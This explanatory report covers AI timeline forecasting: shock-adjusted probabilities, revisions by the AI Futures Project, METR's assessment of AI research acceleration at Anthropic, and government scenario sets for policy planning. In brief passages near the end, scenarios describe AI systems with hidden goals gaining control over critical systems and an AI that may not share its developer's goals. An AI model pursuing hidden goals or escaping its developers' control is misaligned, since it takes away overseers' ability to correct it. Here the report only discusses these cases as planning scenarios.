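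Estimates of the delay a war over Taiwan would cause vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report in which other companies take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A commenter points out that the second estimate dates from 2022 and that TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona. Fifteen years now looks too pessimistic, although chips made in Arizona still need packaging.

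It is also unclear which side an invasion of Taiwan would favor. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it would damage the West's AI much more than China's. The Taiwan essay presents this as less certain, because China depends on Taiwan for much of its own computing power and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it chips. China might also use a blockade to gain access to Taiwanese production, or looser export controls, without a full war.

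Data centres would keep running after chip factories stopped, so AI research would continue for a while. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much it would slow. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and the computing power used for research both grew exponentially. In the paper's model, better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. At METR's doubling time since 2023, time horizons would take 435 days to grow from 16 hours to 160 hours. If computing power grew half as fast, this would take 870 days, and the date of reaching 160 hours would move from March 2028 to May 2029. If no new chips arrived, progress in the model would gradually fade.

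To check how time horizons relate to training computing power, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons rose roughly as the theory predicts, with some levelling off among the largest models. The researchers do not consider this decisive.

The same rule applies to a financial crash, which would leave the factories standing but take away the money to buy their chips. Slower growth in spending can also delay progress considerably. When Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing power slows from about 2028, the projected date at which AI completes one-month tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. Power shortages are easier to foresee because critical grid equipment has lead times of several years, according to *Predicting the Financial Impact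 of Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The gradual limits in the AI Futures Model suit power shortages better than they suit a war.

All these estimates depend on whether computing power is the bottleneck in research. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it is, which rules out AI improving its own software ever faster without more chips. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, by contrast, the majority of progress towards AGI comes from software. If AI researchers learn to get more out of each experiment, a chip shortage in 2028 will slow progress less than the same shortage would have in 2024.

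Shocks can also happen together. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a war over Taiwan alongside those over Ukraine and Iran, while economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble. One commenter adds that a halt to trade between China and the United States could hold back AI in both countries. A planner who treated war, a crash and a chip shortage as independent would overestimate the chance of at least one happening and underestimate how bad the result would be.

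### Correcting a forecast for shocks

A no-shock forecast becomes an overall forecast once the planner adds two estimates: how likely a shock is in each year, and what the forecast would be after one. The formula is:

P(AI by date T) = P(no shock by T) × F(T) + Σ P(first shock in year s) × F(T given a shock in year s)

Here F is the forecast, and the sum runs over every year up to T. The yearly hazard is the chance that a shock occurs in a given year if none has occurred before.

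To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecast that ignores shocks gives some AI milestone no chance of being reached before 2027, a 30% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 65% by the end of 2029. Suppose also that any shock strikes at the start of a year and halts progress for three years. If one strikes in 2028, the chance that the milestone has been reached stays at 30% until the end of 2030.

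| What happens | Chance at 5% hazard | Chance at 15% hazard | Milestone reached by end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 85.7% | 61.4% | 65% |
| Shock in 2029 | 4.5% | 10.8% | 50% |
| Shock in 2028 | 4.8% | 12.8% | 30% |
| Shock in 2027 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0% |

Multiplying each chance by the last column and adding the results gives 59% at a 5% hazard and 49% at 15%, down from 65%. At the 10% a year that Manifold's odds imply for an invasion, it would be 54%.

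The correction is larger for longer forecasts. At a 15% annual hazard, the 2027 figure falls by less than 5 percentage points and the 2029 figure by almost 16. The median moves from the end of 2028 into 2030. Even a 5% annual hazard gives a 40% chance of a shock within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40) and a 71% chance over the 24 years to the end of 2050.

Halting progress for 15 years instead of three would leave the 2029 figure at 49%, because a three-year halt already prevents any progress until then, but it would greatly change the forecast for 2035. If the halt lasted only 20 months, and the no-shock probability rose evenly within each year, the 2029 figure would be about 56%.

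### When progress provokes the response

The formula still holds for regulation and other political responses, but a planner can no longer use the same hazard for fast and slow futures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the odds of regulation to rise massively once people see machines that can think and talk, because people will fear for their jobs and governments will see a threat to national security. They also expect the odds of war to rise, since a country that fears losing its markets and military power to someone else's AGI might attack.

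If a war unrelated to AI has a 15% chance of striking at the start of 2027, the 30% chance of reaching the milestone that year falls to 25.5%. Suppose governments instead impose a halt in half of the futures where the milestone is about to arrive that year, and in no others. They intervene in 15% of all futures, as often as the war strikes, but the chance of reaching the milestone falls to 15%. The halt has a larger effect because it occurs only in futures where the milestone is about to arrive, while the war mostly strikes in futures where it would not have arrived that year anyway.

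An impressive new model can also attract investors, who pay for the computing power needed to build the next one. Or it can alarm voters enough to lead to strict laws. These financial and political reactions widen the range of plausible dates in both directions.

Forecasts can also set off these reactions. Lifland and colleagues predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments do as they ask, the milestone will probably not arrive in 2027, and nobody will learn whether it would have arrived without the pause. If investors instead respond to a forecast by spending more, they could help make it come true.

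This makes a single overall forecast awkward to publish. Suppose the chance of reaching a milestone is 65% without intervention, and the chance that governments prevent it is half the published figure. If the forecaster publishes 65%, the chance of prevention is 32.5%, and the true chance of reaching the milestone falls to 44%. If the forecaster publishes 44%, the chance of prevention is only 22%, and the true chance is 51%. Only a published figure of about 49% would still be accurate after governments reacted to it. Nobody knows nearly this precisely how governments react to forecasts, so it is more informative to publish a forecast that assumes no slowdown and estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

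### Shocks that bring AI sooner

A war could also speed AI up. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what might happen if American or Chinese leaders recognised the importance of AGI during a conflict. They might start secret programmes like the Manhattan Project and attack each other's chip factories and data centres. There would be little room for safety research, let alone for coordination between the two sides.

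It is unclear whether this would bring AGI sooner. A government could merge its leading companies and pool the chips they already own, which might make up for a year or two without new ones. One commenter expects the American government to do this, but thinks the merged company would still reach advanced AI much later because it could not get more computing power. According to the essay, mutual sabotage could also delay AGI significantly.

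In the worked example, if half of the shocks led to a wartime programme that raised the 2029 figure to 80%, whichever year the war began, the overall figure at a 15% hazard would be 60% instead of 49%. That assumption is generous for countries that have just lost their main source of chips. But because a war could speed up AI, a planner cannot treat the no-shock forecast as the fastest possible case. Such a war would also leave less time to make AI safe.

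### Which forecast to use

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, so its forecast should leave out any slowdown it might impose. Otherwise, in the 2027 example, its analysts might report a 15% chance because they expect the government to intervene. Ministers could find 15% tolerable and decide not to intervene, which would raise the chance back to 30%. The analysts should still include the risk of unrelated wars and crashes, which does not depend on what the ministers decide.

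The no-shock forecast is misleading for an investor who has to commit money to a date. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre that will bring in $180 million if the milestone arrives by the end of 2029, and nothing otherwise. To break even on average, it needs the milestone to have at least a 56% chance of arriving by then. At the no-shock forecast of 65%, the expected revenue is $117 million. A 5% hazard reduces that to $107 million, and a 15% hazard reduces it to $88 million, which is less than the company spent. A real calculation would be more complicated, because a chip shortage could raise the value of a data centre that already had its chips.

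The ministry that plans to open its testing programme in October 2029 should use the overall forecast to judge whether the programme will open in time. It should also consider how the shocks would affect its own schedule. A war that delayed advanced AI by cutting off chips could also delay the ministry's secure computers, so it could not count on the war to give it time to catch up.

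## How far the forecasts have missed and moved

The ministry made its decision in October 2026. If it relied on Lifland's August forecast, which gave January 2030 as the median date for an Automated Coder, it expected its testing programme to open three months before then. On 10 November, Lifland and his colleagues published a new forecast in which AI probably passes that milestone and a harder one before the end of 2027. If the new forecast is right, the programme will open about two years too late.

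The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast revisions and the reasons for them, so outsiders can see how far a careful team's dates move and why.

### One team's dates, April 2025 to November 2026

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Superhuman coder | 2027 in one model and 2028 in another; Lifland's own median was 2030 | First forecast in the series |
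| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029. Lifland: 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028. Lifland: mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027. Lifland: January 2030 | A switch from time horizons to coding uplift and revenue |
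| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 | The same switch |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All authors: probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

A superhuman coder and an Automated Coder are roughly equivalent, but a Superhuman AI Researcher should come later, so the fairest comparison for the November forecast is Kokotajlo's August forecast for the same milestone. His date moved by a year or more in under three months. Lifland's moved further, since in August he did not expect even the Automated Coder until 2030.

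The team's December 2025 dates were later mostly because it had rebuilt its model. In the new version, AI speeds up research less in the years before it can do all the coding. That assumption mattered a great deal a year later.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that METR's revised task set showed a faster trend and that three newly tested models had kept to it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes log₂(3) = 1.58 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. His median moved by about 18 months in all, so roughly a third of the shift came from his new judgement about the required time horizon.

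The team also gave some weight to softer evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Events were also moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. If that pace continued, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

The August revision was smaller, at around half a year for each man, and came largely from the change of method. In November the team again took its main evidence from METR, but used a quite different measurement. Two of the three revisions in 2026 therefore relied on METR's work, and any mistake in it would have directly affected the forecast dates.

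### What METR found at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with what METR calls unprecedented access. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how efficiently the company's algorithms used computing power, training and headcount figures, staff surveys, and records of spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

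METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the METR team did not entirely agree on this.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

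Unreleased models raise this estimate. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, lists three such models whose training runs finished between July and October. The earlier estimate was 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference to the new models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

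The confidence interval understates how much the estimate depends on the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

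Planners can compare these figures more easily as waiting times. The table shows how long an advance would take if it needed three years at the old rate. The ministry also needs three years to build its programme.

| Speed compared with the old rate | Where the figure comes from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest estimate under other analysis choices | 33 months |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 28 months |
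| 1.4 | All developers included | 26 months |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 19 months |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 13 months |
| 3 | High figure that would not surprise METR | 12 months |

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. From the 80% guess, Lifland and colleagues calculate an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). The factor falls to 1.45 if AI accounts for only half of the extra speed, and to 1.32 if the 80% applies to the figure for all developers.

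Anthropic staff gave much larger numbers in informal Slack polls, where users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity is different from the company's overall speed. METR also heard that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with only early signs that it could do research alone.

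### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, among other material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have shown competitors how to go faster. That reason is plausible, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

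Because of the redactions, outsiders can inspect the index but mostly not the judgement. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A lesser problem was that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Another was that one member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined the offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

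METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Because Anthropic removed the analysis, outsiders cannot judge whether the last change was justified.

### What one surprise shows

Three months before the report, Lifland and colleagues published probability distributions for how much AI would be speeding up progress. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026.

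An event to which a model gave 4% does not refute the model. It changes how much one should believe the model compared with others, by this rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one model ÷ its probability under the other)

If a rival model had given the same event a 20% chance, compared with the AI Futures model's 4%, the event would shift the odds fivefold towards the rival. A planner who had thought the AI Futures model three times as likely to be right would now favour the rival by five to three, and their confidence in the AI Futures model would fall from 75% to about 38%.

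This treats METR's estimate as the true speed. Suppose instead that METR would report 1.7 or more 80% of the time when the true figure is that high, and 15% of the time when it is not. These rates are invented, but some error is certain. The chance of such a report is then 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 17.6% under the AI Futures model and 28% under the rival model. The odds shift by a factor of only 1.6, and the AI Futures model still has a 65% chance of being right. When a measurement is as uncertain as METR's, its false-positive rate matters about as much as the models' predictions.

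The rival's 20% also has to be written down before the event. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report did not surprise him because the companies had been describing the same thing for months. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. He has a point that others should have listened, but his lack of surprise can't go into the formula without a number written down beforehand. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt did have a number. He had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which was wrong in the same direction as the AI Futures model.

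The surprise is even stronger evidence against the views of anyone who expected less help from AI than the AI Futures team did. If a model gave the event a 1% chance, its odds relative to Kokotajlo's model fall by a factor of up to four. Planners who already thought his team's dates were too early should therefore not take the team's surprise as support for their view.

### From a faster present to a 2027 forecast

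Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate from METR's report when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In one, they kept their existing model and selected only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date was later, because AI's help grew more slowly in the remaining futures than in most of the first selection.

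The selected futures come from the edge of the model's distribution. To reach 1.7 so early, a simulation needs settings that the team originally considered unlikely, such as AI that already chooses experiments as well as a typical researcher. If the model was wrong because of something it leaves out, selecting its most extreme runs will not correct the error. The team looked for the source of the error but could not reach a strong conclusion.

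Their simpler extrapolations avoid this problem. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and other trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use the same recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Cotra also starts from METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but nobody has yet measured whether it will.

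### Other explanations for the speed-up

In a comment made after METR's report on AI progress, posted to the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposes that the late-2025 speed-up in Anthropic's models came from large-scale training in reasoning and had little to do with AI doing research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this kind of training. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If both companies had a speed-up from reasoning training and Anthropic had another from AI assistance, Anthropic's models should have sped up twice, but each company's models have sped up only once.

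METR partly agrees, since it thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. But if progress was roughly steady after the break while AI's contribution rose, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate, which would be a coincidence. That is possible, because the gains from a new training method tend to shrink once a company has spent heavily on it. But nostalgebraist's account fits steady progress without this coincidence. METR's best reply is its report that some growth rates had recently risen further, though Anthropic has redacted much of the information readers would need to judge this.

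*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's chart and shows that the data also fit a different trend, with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, and then growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase in the growth rate, it would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.5. That is still well above what Greenblatt expected, so the pace remains surprising under this fit, though less so.

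Better data on timing could distinguish between these explanations. If AI is helping to build better AI, which then helps more, Anthropic's scores should rise faster in each half of 2027. If the company has only caught up with OpenAI's training methods, its scores should keep rising at about the present rate.

### The evidence from real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses other data to argue that superintelligence is much further away than these forecasts imply. Besides the 33-fold gap between extrapolations from METR's benchmark and real work at OpenAI, he finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of tasks agents can complete by more than a hundredfold. Lifland and colleagues, who measure help from AI instead, calculate that it is running five months ahead of the scenario.

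A specialist might finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which explains part of the 33-fold gap. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings, which is five months at METR's fastest rate. Naam is right that this difference cannot account for the whole gap.

Averaging over different kinds of work can also make an 80% time horizon look very short. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models for users. Suppose that, at every task length, a quarter of a company's tasks were of the last kind and agents succeeded at 95% of the rest. Their overall success rate would be 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 95% = 77.5% at every length, so they would have no 80% time horizon, even though they did most of the work very well.

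Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that slower growth continues, it matters more than the current size of the gap. Going from the 16-minute tasks Naam calculates for OpenAI to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires 7.2 doublings, which would end around March 2029 at four months each or around January 2031 at seven. But June to October is only long enough for about one doubling on the fast trend, and OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. I would want another year of these figures before relying on the slower rate.

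His data are consistent with METR's finding, because agents that often fail can still speed up research when people check their work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this answer means that a team of 60 with agents is worth about as much to them as 100 without, so the agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. This is a rough, self-reported figure for labour, and the effect on overall progress should be smaller because experiments also need computing power.

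Naam's evidence bears more directly on the forecast for 2027. A company that relied only on AI researchers would have nobody left to catch their failures, and his figures show that agents are far from ready for that. METR's benchmarks provide little evidence on this point, since AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's models have nearly reached the top score on more and more of its tests. In METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

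Naam also mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments and staff.

### Panels that missed

Larger groups have not predicted the pace of progress any better. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the same panel forecasts it for 2050.

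The experts' miss on the short forecast is a reason to trust the panel less about next year's models and to put somewhat more probability on AGI arriving before 2050, but it does not justify a precise new date. If progress were running 1.5 times as fast as the experts assumed, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to 16, and AGI would arrive in 2042. That calculation assumes that the experts made the same mistake about everything. They were predicting test scores, while AGI as the institute defines it must also succeed at office work that no benchmark covers.

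In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for general AI later while other informed forecasters moved theirs earlier. In late July, Metaculus's question list gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Some of the difference in direction may come from the rules for settling these questions, because a system can become far more useful to programmers without meeting any of the conditions.

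### How much error to allow for

Lifland's median for automating coding went from 2030 to 2032, back to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. If the harder milestone was likely to arrive in 2027, the coding median must have been about 2027 or earlier by November. These changes ranged from about half a year to more than two years, all within 19 months. For milestones in coding and AI research, a planner should allow for an error of at least two years in either direction, even when the forecast is recent and careful. For AGI defined across all office work, the allowance has to be decades.

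The run of earlier dates in 2026 is a weak reason to subtract a year or two from every new forecast, because a good forecaster has already tried to account for any shift they can predict. If the AI Futures team could tell that its next date would be earlier, it would publish the earlier date now. Its record contains three moves earlier and one long move later, which is too few to establish a bias. Anyone who expected dates only to come closer would have been wrong in December 2025, when the team moved its forecast later.

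The kind of milestone is a better clue to whether a forecast will prove too slow or too fast. Recent forecasts of benchmark scores and of how much AI helps researchers have been too slow, so planners should allow more room for these milestones to arrive early. They should allow more room for delay with AI working unsupervised, because forecasts of it have looked too fast when checked against company data. The ministry's inspectors could therefore face far more capable models well before October 2029, while the companies that built them still employ plenty of human researchers.

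## Scenario sets and what governments do with them

Even careful forecasts of AI progress can be wrong by years, so a ministry cannot build its plan around a single date. It can instead test its plan against a scenario set, which is a handful of contrasting futures. The ministry can then plan without knowing when AI will automate research, as long as it knows which parts of its plan would fail if that happened in 2027, in 2040 or not at all.

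### How to build a set

People build a scenario set by choosing the uncertainties that matter most, combining their possible values, discarding the combinations that make no sense, and writing up the rest as stories. Users then test policies against each story. *The future of AI* (2025), by a European think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, is a useful example because the centre also published its method.

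The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine that could change major decisions and were reasonably independent of one another. It set aside a global recession and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. It also set aside job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a 1.7-fold speedup, so the answer was probably still no. Other questions are whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

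Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The centre describes four kinds that it threw out:

- an AI race between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as urgent enough;
- one developer a year ahead of everyone while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement;
- no reliable way to align advanced AI, in a world where AI research is not automated, because the problem would be less pressing;
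- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse.

Together these rules leave 210 combinations, but only some of the rules are meant to remove inconsistent ones. The centre considers harmless open-weight models plausible but left them out because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. A ministry considering a ban on the most powerful open models would therefore find them only in scenarios where they do harm. The rule about a leading developer also removes more than it should, because both conditions would be true without contradiction if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone.

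The centre then used its own judgement to group the remaining combinations into ten stories, which it revised with 20 experts from outside industry. It had assumed that an AI race between America and China would end in acute conflict. The experts suggested that the race might settle into a long standoff, so the centre wrote both endings. The final five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether automated research leads to fast progress, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

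Suppose the ministry is testing a proposed ban on publishing any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the Plateau scenario, data and money run short, and in 2027 the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than any public one. In the ending "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better and investment collapses. Cheap open models help AI spread, and the ban might have kept some of them off the market.

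In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the large training run succeeds. Four months later a rival publishes a comparable model, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards. Hackers use it against shops, logistics networks and local governments. Governments pass the same ban in 2028, too late to withdraw the copies. The ministry's ban only helps if it is in force before the rival publishes its model, so the ministry has to pass it before anyone knows whether the large training run will succeed.

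### The British and OECD sets

The British government's scientific advisers use a similar method. For their first set of scenarios, in 2023, they chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to 13 by checking for consistency, and experts voted for the final five. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set and treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

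The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ only in the pace of progress. It bases them on published research, trend data up to October 2025 and interviews with nine experts. For each scenario, it rates AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level.

| | Government Office for Science | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) |
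|---|---|---|
| What varies | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Pace of AI progress |
| Slowest futures | Slow Burn and Open Frontier: AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended tasks | Progress Stalls: AI stays at roughly its 2025 level |
| Middle futures | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy: AI can do most tasks of a remote worker | Progress Slows: AI does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. Progress Continues: it does digital projects that take about a month |
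| Fastest future | Take-Off: from 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Progress Accelerates: by 2030, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks |
| Shocks | Dated events within the stories | Possible causes of a trajectory |
| Probabilities | None | None |

The British set has no scenario in which AI stops improving. Even the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. An official who wants to know whether a policy would still work if progress stopped completely has to use the OECD's set.

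The British set is better for testing a policy against a shock. In Slow Burn, AI share prices fall sharply in 2028, credit tightens and many start-ups collapse. In Open Frontier, an international conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of computing power. Hobbs and colleagues mention falling investment, public caution and government policy as possible causes of a slowdown, but do not write a separate story for each. A ministry could read Progress Stalls without learning whether to expect a recession as well, which would greatly affect its budget.

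The two sets also treat government action differently. The British scenarios assume that the British government does not intervene, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. In the OECD's set, policy may itself cause progress to stall or slow. If the ministry tests a strict licensing law against Progress Stalls, it should first decide whether the law caused the stall. Otherwise it might conclude that the stall makes the law unnecessary, even though the law caused it.

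The British set is again more useful for questions about safety. In Take-Off, AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems, while in Transformation Economy they are generally safe but displace many office workers. Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI can do but leave open whether anyone can control it.

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, although its foreword doesn't name the policies. It wants the new set to become a shared baseline for long-term planning. That could be valuable even if every scenario is wrong in its details, because a labour ministry planning for slow progress would notice if the defence ministry were planning for take-off. The OECD's trajectories reached governments through the safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

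### A retraining programme in four futures

Hobbs and colleagues use METR's time horizons to make their trajectories more concrete. They start from a horizon of 137 minutes, meaning that AI succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person that long. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once and then stays the same. In Progress Continues, it doubles every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the last.

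The model behind *AI 2027* also makes the last assumption, which titotal criticised. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their 10% figure is relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, and in 2034 if it were 3% faster.

By mid-2030, the task lengths reach 4 hours, 2 days, 24 days and more than a month. The calculation counts 24 hours of work in a day, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than 14 ordinary working weeks. A month is about 730 hours, which would take a full-time employee over four months.

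Suppose the employment ministry opens a two-year course in mid-2028 for office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. It trains them to set tasks for AI systems and check the results. The first graduates look for work in mid-2030.

| Trajectory | Growth in AI task length during the course | What happens to the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | None | The skills are useful, but fewer people need retraining |
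| Progress Slows | About 2.5 times | It works well, because AI needs people to define tasks and review decisions |
| Progress Continues | About 11 times | Many graduates have learned to supervise work that AI now manages by itself |
| Progress Accelerates | Several hundred times or more | AI can do almost all the digital work the course prepares people for |

The length of the course is a large part of the problem in the Progress Continues scenario. A student who enrols in 2028 to supervise projects ten times longer than AI can handle at that point will find that AI can handle them by graduation. Over a six-month course, the length of the projects AI can handle would grow only by a factor of 1.8. In Progress Accelerates, even a short course leads to jobs that soon disappear.

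The ministry could train people as electricians or carers instead. In Progress Continues, AI scores 3 out of 5 for handling physical objects and 4 for solving problems, so this version of the programme would work better in that scenario. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a variant called "Digital-Only AI", in which robots barely improve and manual work is safer still. Even in Progress Accelerates, robots mostly lag behind people unless a company has built them for a particular job.

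But there might not be enough manual jobs. If 300,000 office workers trained as electricians and there were only 50,000 vacancies, most would not find work and wages would fall. The ministry would then need to provide income support, which the original programme doesn't include.

### Scenario scrutiny

The retraining example starts with several futures and tests one policy in each. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a related test that starts with the policy. The policy's author must write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious way to serve their own interests.

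Retraining is one of the project's examples. Past automation created new jobs for the workers it displaced, so a government might expect retraining to work again. But if AI can do all office work, the author has to explain where the workers go, how long before robots take those jobs too, and why companies renting out AI labour would leave that work to people. The project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal for general, human-level AI. That conclusion is fair under Progress Accelerates, but retraining does well in Progress Slows, so the author and the critic may really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

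Writing a scenario can also reveal that a plan needs something that does not exist yet. In a scenario about how the American government should act, the AI Futures Project wanted to have the United States and China pause development before AI could replace human programmers. It then realised that neither country would have the technology to check whether the other was complying. The project went back and added an urgent programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and changed its view of what governments should do first.

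Another example is laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a leading American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not share its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to help the company decide whether to keep using the system and risk losing control of it, or stop and give up its lead.

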